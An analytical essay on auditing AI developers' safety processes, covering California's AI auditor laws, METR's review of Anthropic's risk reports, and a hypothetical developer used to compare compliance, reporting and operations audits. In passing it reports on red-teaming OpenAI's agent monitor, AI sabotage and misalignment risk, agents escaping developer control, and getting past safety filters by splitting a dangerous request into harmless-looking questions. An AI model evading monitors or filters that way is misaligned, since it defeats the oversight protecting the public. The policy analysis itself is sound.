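In September 2026, California passed two laws on AI auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent AI verification organisations, while AB 1405 requires a state agency to set up a registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. After that date, unregistered people may not perform a "covered AI audit". None of the provisions Xinhua describes requires developers to commission such an audit.

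Both laws define a covered AI audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed for compliance with state law. This definition concerns control over compliance and is close to the second task in Illinois. An outside team's test of whether a model can write malware would not obviously fall within it, even if most people would call the test a safety audit.

OpenAI supported the two laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them, arguing that California would be creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. The early history of internal control gives this argument some support, since the accounting profession spent decades revising its definition of the term. But waiting also has a drawback, because Illinois developers will need auditors a year before California's registry has to exist.

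### METR's review of Anthropic's August report

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes risk reports arguing that the danger from its models is low. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of these reports. It published its most detailed work on 5 November 2026, in two papers. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examines the section of Anthropic's August report on what could happen if AI takes over much of the work of developing AI. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much faster Anthropic's models are improving.

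METR had far more access than a reader of the public report. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent about eleven weeks at Anthropic, between 12 August and 29 October, doing the work of roughly 2.5 full-time employees. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic also gave them a private version of the August report. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

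*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an important difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, though the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

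Anthropic's safety framework has a threshold at 2, so even the small difference between 1.97 and 2 can matter. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded from the published evidence that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

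METR's own conclusions belong to different objectives:

| Conclusion | Objective |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, as Anthropic had argued | Operations |
| The public report understated how much AI was accelerating research | Reporting |
| Anthropic had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold by then | Compliance, since the threshold is part of the framework |

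The last of these is well short of a finding that Anthropic broke its framework, and none of them is a conclusion about internal control. An auditor of controls over Anthropic's safety reporting would have asked how the public version came to sound more certain than the private one, who had to approve the difference, and whether the approval procedure would catch a larger discrepancy next time.

METR's estimate also differs from an auditor's clean or adverse opinion in that it conveys uncertainty. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. Reporting this uncertainty is more honest for a question like this one, though it makes the estimate harder for a regulator to act on.

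### Redactions and a check that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's publications, and METR could disclose the removals. In the companion assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions, but wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

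Readers of an ICFR opinion see even less, because the auditor does not publish its working papers and a clean report contains almost nothing about what the tests found. Investors accept this partly because the auditor follows a public standard and PCAOB inspectors can examine the working papers later. METR chose its own methods, and no regulator inspects its work. The redactions would matter less if someone independent could read the redacted material.

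A more serious departure from auditing practice was an unfinished check. METR had planned to examine how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety research and making models more capable, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. Under AS 2201, an auditor whose client restricts the work in this way must withdraw or decline to give an opinion. METR could publish its other findings because it was not giving a single opinion on the whole, and it disclosed the gap.

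METR also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. It noted that companies could deny it access in future if it criticised redactions. Accounting firms have a similar reason to soften their criticism of the clients who pay them, but a listed company cannot respond by going without an auditor.

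### Other outside reviews

METR's earlier work for Anthropic relied on less access or covered a narrower question. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined the claim that two Claude models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own. Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts. In March, METR (2026) reviewed the original and a revised draft of a similar report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6.

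A few months later, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) raised substantive objections to a February report. It cited METR's research on how difficult it is to get calibrated answers from staff surveys like the one Anthropic had used. METR also thought that Anthropic's argument overlooked a large acceleration of research before full automation, which is roughly what METR reported finding in November.

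Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined another part of the August report, using only the internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions and METR changed none of its conclusions. According to the contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the section is a chain of eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that expected harm from known misalignment is low. A reviewer can find a gap in such an argument from the text alone, but would still be relying on the company's own account, as would someone who judged Harrow Bakeries' label checks from the bakery's description of them.

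The same August report shows what a document review can miss. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in which its bioweapon classifiers, the filters meant to block dangerous requests and answers, had not covered conversations with contractors. Anthropic also downgraded one of its own verdicts from February. The control existed but did not operate everywhere it should have. An auditor testing operation would take a list of every system through which people can reach the models and check whether the filter was running on each. Even this test would miss the gap if the list left out the contractors' system.

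Some reviews have come closer to this kind of testing. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks inside OpenAI looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. Bot Mutiny reports that they found vulnerabilities, that OpenAI says it has patched the ones affecting production, and that METR has not verified the fixes. The evaluators tested an operating control directly but did not conclude whether OpenAI's control over its agents as a whole was effective.

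METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could operate outside those companies' control. In COSO's terms, the assessment had an operations objective. The companies took part voluntarily.

### Proposals for wider audits

The two main research proposals differ in scope. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Homewood et al., 2025) proposes that an independent party assess whether a developer is following its own safety framework. The paper compares options for who does the review, what information the reviewer sees, how to assess compliance and how much to publish, and it suggests a minimal, a more ambitious and a comprehensive version of each. It acknowledges drawbacks, including the risk that confidential information leaks. The proposal resembles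 the 2025 Illinois bill, but a company could adopt it without a law.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) calls for auditors with secure access to non-public information to verify developers' safety and security claims and evaluate their systems and practices against relevant standards. Verifying claims falls under COSO's reporting objective. Evaluating practices could fall under compliance if a standard prescribes a procedure, or under operations if it prescribes an acceptable level of risk.

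They also define four "AI Assurance Levels", which range from an audit of a system over a limited period to continuous verification designed to withstand deception by the company. These levels describe how much confidence a reader can have in a conclusion. The choice of what to audit still matters, because an auditor could be extremely confident that a developer had followed a weak framework.

Supporters of such audits often compare AI auditors to accountants. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* predicts that AI auditors will act like financial accounting firms, verifying safety protocols and legal compliance. Accounting firms do verify compliance for federal grants and for brokers, but not in their audits under Section 404.

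| Arrangement | Subject | Main objective | Does an outsider have to examine it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | The developer's framework and published safety information | Compliance and reporting | No |
| EU Code, safety and security chapter | Whether risks are acceptable, and whether the framework is adequate and followed | Operations and compliance | Evaluators generally test the model; the developer assesses its framework |
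| Illinois SB 315 | Compliance with the Act, and the controls over it | Compliance | Yes, every year from 2028 |
| Homewood and colleagues' proposal | Whether the developer follows its framework | Compliance | Only if the developer agrees |
| Brundage and colleagues' proposal | Safety and security claims, systems and practices | Reporting, with compliance or operations depending on the standard | Yes, for the proposed audit |

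### Anthropic's first audit under Section 404

Anthropic, a leading AI developer, listed its shares in November 2026 and now has to report on internal control under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The SEC lets a newly listed company leave both management's assessment and the auditor's attestation out of its first annual report. If Anthropic's financial year matches the calendar year, both would be due with its second annual report, for 2027, in early 2028. Its revenue is much too high for the exemption Congress gave smaller newly listed companies in 2012.

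The SEC's May 2026 proposal could delay the attestation by four years, because it would require one only after a company has been reporting for 60 months. Anthropic would reach that point in November 2031, and its first attestation would come with its 2031 annual report, in early 2032. Its managers would still have to assess ICFR in the meantime.

Under the current rules, Anthropic would face two very different outside examinations of internal control at about the same time, since the Illinois audits also begin in 2028. The Section 404 auditor would test whether Anthropic records its revenue and its spending on computing power correctly. The split between safety and capabilities research that METR had planned to check would probably not matter in this audit, because both count as research expenses. Switching off a bioweapon filter for eleven months would not be a material weakness unless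 it exposed the accounts to a material error.

Some of Anthropic's safety statements have nevertheless entered its securities filings. Anthropic had filed its registration statement, the S-1, with the SEC by late October, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. In it, the company warned that it "may imminently meet" the acceleration threshold that Cotra describes. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Its disclosure controls will cover similar statements in its regular reports, but the Section 404 auditor will not attest to them.

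## Which objective an audit of AI safety processes would have to fix

Before auditors can judge an AI developer's safety processes, someone has to decide what those processes are for, because the same lapse can be serious under one objective and irrelevant under another. The option that leaves the fewest gaps is for auditors to sign an opinion on compliance and reporting while technical evaluators separately estimate how dangerous the models are. It is also the most expensive option, and it requires someone other than the developer to set part of the criteria.

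### Three definitions of control over AI safety

COSO's special-purpose definitions keep the general definition of internal control but replace its three categories with a single objective. The same method gives three definitions of control over AI safety. They are new constructions, and no standard-setter, legislature or developer has adopted them. In each one, control over AI safety is a process by which the developer's board, managers and staff gain reasonable assurance of one thing:

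- Compliance: the developer does what its safety framework and AI safety laws require.
- Reporting: what the developer publishes about its models' dangerous abilities, its safeguards and its own conduct is accurate and leaves out nothing important.
- Operations: the developer keeps the risk of severe harm from its models within a stated limit. Where outside events can upset that objective, a weaker standard applies, and the board and managers need only know in time how large the risk is.

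| | Compliance | Reporting | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | The framework and the laws | Rules on what to publish, and the evidence behind each statement | A limit on risk, and a way to measure it |
| Who sets them | Mostly the developer, with some duties from legislatures | Legislatures in part; nobody has written an equivalent of accounting principles | The developer's board, unless a regulator sets a limit |
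| Severe deficiency: a reasonable possibility that controls will fail to prevent, or detect in time... | the release of a model without a step that the framework makes a condition of release | a false statement or omission that would change an informed reader's view of the risk | a specified severe harm or, under the weaker standard, a risk above the limit that the board does not know about |
| Meaning of a clean opinion | The developer is unlikely to skip a required step unnoticed | Readers can rely on what the developer publishes | Severe harm is unlikely or, under the weaker standard, the board knows how large the risk is |

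The severe deficiencies are worded like the PCAOB's definition of a material weakness, but some phrases need new meanings. In an audit of financial controls, "in time" effectively means before the company publishes its accounts. For a required safety test, it would have to mean before the developer releases the model, or before its own staff start using it widely, because someone who has already obtained instructions for a weapon will still have them after the developer finds the mistake.

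A usable test of what is material in reporting already exists. Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), defines a risk report as "significantly redacted" if the redactions remove information that "a reasonable external safety researcher would consider important", so that someone with only the public version could not properly assess the report's conclusions. An auditor could apply the same test to errors in the report.

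"Reasonable possibility" is harder to adapt. Accountants use it for anything more likely than "remote". That threshold works for a skipped test, but a 1 in 200 chance each year that a model helps someone cause an epidemic might well count as remote, and few people would accept that risk. An operations definition therefore needs a number, or at least a much stricter phrase, set by someone with the authority to accept risks on the public's behalf.

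### A test, a filter and a published score

Imagine a developer called Medway, whose safety framework has three rules:

1. Before releasing a model, staff test how much it could help someone make a dangerous pathogen, and score it from 0 to 100.
2. If the score is above 60, Medway releases the model only with filters that block such requests.
3. On the day of release, Medway publishes the score and says whether the filters are on.

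Medway's newest model is dangerous enough that it would score 71 if tested. Its release could go wrong in several ways. Staff might skip the test and release the model without filters. They might test it and switch on the filters, but publish a score of 52 instead of 71. Or they might follow every rule and publish the right score, and a user could still get past the filters by splitting one dangerous request into forty harmless-looking questions.

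| Failure | Compliance | Reporting | Operations, strict standard | Operations, weaker standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff skipped the test | Caught | Caught, unless Medway openly says that it did not test the model | Caught, because the model has no filters | Caught, because the board cannot know how large the risk is |
| Medway published the wrong score | Caught, because rule 3 requires the score | Caught | Missed | Missed, if the board saw the right score |
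| Staff followed every rule but the filters failed | Missed | Missed, unless Medway had exaggerated how well the filters work | Caught, if other users could easily do the same | Missed, if the board knew how often the filters fail |

"Caught" means the failure counts against the controls in scope. The failure would not always lead to an adverse opinion, because reasonable assurance allows for occasional failures.

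For the skipped test, the auditor would ask what should have stopped the release. If any product manager can release a model with no test result on file, Medway has a severe deficiency, even in a year when staff happen to test every model. If the release system requires a result and two engineers conspired to forge one, the auditor might still conclude that the control was effective.

The compliance audit catches the wrong score only because Medway's framework includes rule 3. Without that rule, Medway could publish any score and still comply with its framework, although it might break a law against false statements. Only the strict operations standard reveals the failure that could do the most harm, in which everyone followed the rules.

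### The case for auditing compliance

Compliance is the easiest objective to check because it mostly concerns actions that leave records. If Medway released twelve models last year, an auditor could compare the date of each test with the date of each release. The auditor could then try to release a dummy model with no test result and see whether the system blocks it.

Most real frameworks are less precise than Medway's, so someone must first turn them into controls an auditor can test. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) shows how to do this. It starts from the objective that a safety case, a written argument that a model is safe enough, should stay accurate after release. It then lists five controls that would support that objective, including two named people who monitor the safety case and a quarterly review of possible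 threats. The reviewer tests a random sample of controls and records whether each one is in place.

Homewood and colleagues rate the four largest accounting firms high on experience with compliance reviews but low on AI expertise, and give AI evaluation firms the opposite ratings.

Some promises are too vague to test. Homewood and colleagues cite a clause in an earlier version of Anthropic's policy under which the company "may also solicit external expert input" before certain decisions. Anthropic could comply by doing nothing. Homewood and colleagues recommend promises that state a condition and a response, such as consulting an outside expert whenever a test score falls within a certain range.

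Anthropic has moved partly in the other direction. In its 2026 policy, it calls specific lists of controls for future, more capable models "overly rigid" and instead asks for a strong argument that the risk is low. This may be better for safety, because a fixed list could be useless against an unforeseen danger, but it gives a compliance auditor less to test. The auditor can check that the developer wrote an argument and that the right people approved it, but a specialist has to judge whether the argument is strong. Anthropic already plans to commission a compliance review about once a year, which its policy says will cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

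### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

The greater difficulty with compliance is that the developer writes the criteria and can change them. The first version of Anthropic's policy, published in September 2023, set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. It committed the company to pause development and release if a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which dropped that commitment.

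The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. Its main argument is that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

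Anthropic (2026) also said that its capability levels had proved far more ambiguous than it expected, so it often could not tell whether a model had passed one. It acknowledged that it could have kept the old structure and defined the higher safeguards so that compliance was easy, but said this would have undermined the policy's spirit. A less candid developer could define its safeguards that way, and an auditor checking only for compliance would have no grounds to object.

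The old commitment was weaker than it looked. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that a footnote had let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same level without equivalent safeguards. They had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause. Anthropic also kept its existing safeguards, and it still promises to delay in some circumstances, for example to wait, if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained.

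Opinions on the rewrite differed. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments. Williams and Freund were critical at first but became more positive, partly because they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep.

A compliance auditor would not have to take a side, since only the version in force matters under this scope. Suppose a developer with Anthropic's policy releases a model that has passed a dangerous level, without the safeguards it had planned. In January 2026 the auditor would have had to report a serious breach, unless the footnote applied. In March the same release could have complied fully if the developer kept its remaining promises, such as publishing its risk assessment.

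The rewrite would have passed too. Under the 2026 policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governing body. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no advance notice.

Small changes can have the same effect. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and found, among other shortfalls, that it had finished one set of tests three days after a three-month deadline. The next version of the policy extended the interval to six months. The delay was harmless, the company disclosed it voluntarily, and its reason for the change, that rushing makes tests worse, is plausible. But tests finished three months after the old deadline would now comply.

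Anthropic has also changed the policy more often since February, with version 3.1 in early April, 3.2 in late April and 3.3 in May. Its policy page, updated on 2 December, lists version 3.4, effective from July, as the latest. An auditor covering the whole of 2026 would have had to apply six versions. Some changes made the policy stricter, such as version 3.2, which let the trust request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers.

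The auditor would also need to know which document the audit covers. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties. An audit under a state law might therefore examine that framework rather than the policy whose rewrite caused the argument in February.

A developer can also behave better than its policy requires. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic delayed its latest model by six weeks to work on safeguards, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the decision as a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Chief executive Dario Amodei said he could extend the delay if the company had not made enough progress by January. Since April the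 policy has stated explicitly that Anthropic is free to pause even when the policy does not require it. Because such a pause is optional, an auditor reporting only on compliance would give Anthropic no credit for the delay and would not necessarily find fault if it ended too early.

Audit rules could reduce the problem by having the auditor apply the strictest version of the framework in force during the year, or list every change that loosened a requirement. A law could delay such changes by 90 days or set minimum requirements for all frameworks. An AI developer's own policy would probably not meet the SEC's requirements for a control framework, which include being free from bias and having been released for public comment.

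None of these rules is simple to apply. The February rewrite removed the pause commitment and added regular risk reports, and Williams and Freund needed some time to decide whether they liked the result. An auditor would have to say which changes loosened the policy, and a waiting period would also delay rewrites that are mostly improvements.

### The case for auditing reporting

The main advantage of a reporting objective is that a developer can't change the result of a test it has already run, though it can rewrite its framework. Reporting is also the closest of the three objectives to Section 404, because customers, insurers and regulators rely on a developer's published statements much as investors rely on a company's accounts. An audit of reporting would examine how a draft risk report turns into the published one. METR found that Anthropic's "less than two" had replaced a more informative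 figure at this stage.

Some statements are much easier to audit than others. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verification, confirming that a specific claim is true, from evaluation, measuring or analysing what a system or company is like. An auditor can check the test log and repeat the test to verify that Medway's model scored 71. But "the risk from this model is low" is a conclusion, and the auditor could say only whether Medway had a reasonable basis for it.

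Even a reasonable basis may be hard to establish. Anthropic wrote in February that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing them does not show that the risk is high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials end.

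A reporting audit also needs rules on what a developer must publish, or a developer could pass by saying very little. If Medway replaced its score with the sentence "We test our models carefully", an auditor might find nothing false in it. Anthropic's policy requires its risk reports to cover the dangers it considered, its test results, its safeguards and its reasons for thinking the benefits justify the risks. These requirements are a good start on reporting rules, but they apply only to Anthropic, which can change them.

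The most serious objection to this scope is that an accurate report may describe a dangerous process. Suppose Medway publishes the score of 71, adds that its filters stop only half the attempts to get past them, and explains that it is releasing the model because its competitors have similar ones. The report is accurate, so the auditor gives a clean opinion.

Anthropic's policy allows for a milder version of this. The company promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the danger from other developers' models. Williams and Freund value that openness, but they doubt that the public would react to a report in which the company admits unacceptable risk as it would to a pause.

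Accurate reports protect people who can act on them. An investor who reads that a company is losing money can sell the shares. A hospital that reads Medway's report can buy a different model, but switching does not protect its patients from someone who uses Medway's model to make a pathogen. For such dangers, an honest report helps mainly if a regulator reads it and has the power to stop the release.

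### The case for auditing operations

Most people who ask whether an AI developer has passed a safety audit want to know whether its models are safe. That is an operations question, the kind COSO's framework is least useful for answering, because the 2013 text includes "maintaining safe operations" among the objectives to which the weaker standard normally applies.

COSO allows a stronger conclusion where an organisation can reasonably predict outside events and reduce their effect to an acceptable level. Airlines can do this to some extent with winter weather, because they have decades of records and the weather doesn't change in response to their plans. Attacks on an AI developer's filters are harder to predict, because attackers study the filters and change their methods when one stops working.

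Testing is also limited by the number of attempts it requires. Suppose evaluators make 300 independent attempts to get past Medway's filters and all of them fail. A standard statistical rule lets them be 95 per cent confident that the true success rate is below about 3 divided by 300, or 1 per cent. If malicious users make 10,000 attempts a year, up to 100 could still succeed. To be equally confident that no more than about one would succeed, the evaluators would need some 30,000 attempts, all unsuccessful. Even then, the result would apply only to attackers who use the same methods as the evaluators.

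Other safety objectives are largely within a developer's control. For example, running a filter on every system through which people can reach a model, which Anthropic failed to do for eleven months, depends mostly on the developer's own staff. In an operations audit, an auditor could give a strong opinion on objectives like this one, but the opinion would cover the safety routine and not the remaining risk.

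Developers can also set measurable targets for how well a safeguard works. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes one from February 2026. The company wanted an internal method of finding ways past its chemical and biological weapons filters that worked at least as well as its bug bounty, which pays outsiders who find them. It built an automated system, compared the results with those of bounties it had run between April and September, and declared the goal complete on 6 October, almost three months early.

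An auditor could check that comparison, but Anthropic chose the goal and the measure and graded the result. Finding more weaknesses than the bounty hunters is useful, but it does not show how many attackers would still succeed. Anthropic also describes such goals as public but not binding, so missing one would not have broken its policy.

If auditors cannot support the strict standard, they are left with the weaker one and might attest only that the board knows the level of risk. Suppose evaluators tell Medway's directors that about 1 in 50 determined users will get past the filters, and the directors accept this. Medway would receive a clean opinion, just as Harrow Bakeries could have effective control over its operations while throwing away 9 per cent of its bread.

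Such an opinion would still be useful because it would expose a company where the safety team cannot get bad news to the directors, or where nobody has measured the risk. Homewood and colleagues warn that employees may withhold problems from reviewers because they fear retaliation or have a financial interest in the company's success, and they could withhold problems from the board for the same reasons. An auditor could take ten serious findings by the safety team and check how many reached the directors before the next release.

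How much the public benefits depends on what the directors do with the information. A board can meet the weaker standard while knowingly accepting a high risk. Publishing the board's risk limit and latest estimate would help outsiders distinguish such a board from a cautious one, but the audit would then address a reporting objective, because the auditor would be checking a published statement.

### Attesting to compliance and reporting, and assessing operations

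The three objectives do not all need the same kind of conclusion. An audit firm could attest to Medway's compliance and reporting, and leave operations to technical evaluators, who would give an estimate and their reasons instead of a verdict of "effective". The firm would report that Medway's controls should stop an untested release and keep false scores out of its publications. The evaluators would attack the filters for several weeks and might report that 1 in 50 determined users would get through, with a plausible range from 1 in 20 to 1 in 200. Their estimate would reveal the weak filters, which an audit of only compliance and reporting would miss.

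Compliance and reporting also make each other harder to evade. Suppose Medway raises the threshold in rule 2 from 60 to 75 just before it releases the model that scored 71. The model no longer needs filters, so a compliance audit finds nothing wrong. But Medway would leave something important out of its published report if it did not disclose that the model would have needed filters under the old threshold. If Medway instead stops publishing scores, it may make no false statement, but it breaks rule 3.

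Medway could escape both by deleting rule 3 and saying as little as possible about the change, so someone else has to set a minimum. A law could require every framework to include a test before release and an accurate account of the result, and let the developer write the rest.

Several proposals divide the work similarly. Homewood and colleagues distinguish compliance reviews from adequacy reviews, which assess whether a framework is good enough to control the risk. The more ambitious version of their compliance review pairs a large accounting firm with an AI evaluation firm. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation that would include both testing and auditing and, separately, "embedded evaluators" with access like an employee's. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators.

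Homewood and colleagues expect more complicated contracts and blurred responsibility when several firms share the work of reviewing one company. If a weak filter lets someone obtain instructions for a pathogen, the audit firm could say that filters were the evaluators' job, and the evaluators could say that they had given only an estimate.

A harder problem is that the two jobs overlap. Before the accountants can confirm that Medway ran the test in rule 1, they need to know what counts as running it. In its 2024 review, Anthropic found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, such as letting it reason step by step. A test like that could give Medway's model a score of 50 instead of 71. The accountants would see a completed test with a score below the threshold, and only a specialist would see that the score understated the model's abilities.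 The accountants would have to rely on the evaluators for part of their opinion, unless the framework described the test in enough detail for them to check it.

Despite these problems, the combination suits the evidence better than a single opinion on everything. An auditor can firmly establish from records whether staff followed a procedure, but cannot establish from the available tests whether a catastrophe will happen. An auditor who gave an unqualified opinion that a developer's models were safe would therefore be claiming more than anyone can currently show. Brundage and colleagues consider the two highest of their four assurance levels not yet feasible.

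### Starting with one objective

A regulator might reasonably start with a single objective, because it would have to agree on only one severity threshold, and a small number of qualified auditors could learn the work before taking on more. Judging by the first years of Section 404, auditing even one objective can cost far more than the regulator expects.

Which objective to audit first depends on who writes the criteria. If a law sets a minimum for every framework, compliance is the better choice, because auditors can test it with methods they already have. If developers can still write and rewrite their own frameworks, reporting is better, because a developer that weakens its policy would at least have to describe the result accurately. Operations is a poor choice for a first signed opinion, though evaluators can publish estimates before anyone settles the other questions.

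This approach risks making the first scope the only one, as happened with financial reporting under Section 404. A law that began with compliance could guard against this by setting a date for adding reporting, or at least for deciding whether to add it.

A narrow opinion may also mislead people who take it as a verdict on safety. Brundage and colleagues describe a persistent "expectations gap" in financial auditing, where the public believes that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, though auditors have promised much less. The gap could be wider for AI. An opinion that covered only whether Medway's staff had followed three rules could easily be reported as "Medway passes independent safety audit." A government department that believed the headline might skip its own checks, which would leave it less safe than if there had been no audit.

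This is the strongest argument against any narrow audit, but it doesn't show that having no audit would be better. Without an audit, the department would have only Medway's word that it had tested the model. The risk of misunderstanding is a reason to control how developers use the result. The opinion could be titled "Report on compliance with Medway's safety framework", and the auditors could state in its first paragraph that they did not assess whether the model was safe to release. A rule could forbid Medway from advertising the opinion without that sentence, since many readers will see only the advertisement.

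The opinion should also expire. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. They suggest that auditors should list the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding should lapse when one of them no longer holds. For example, if Medway gave its model access to laboratory software in March, a January finding that its filters were adequate would lapse until someone tested them again.
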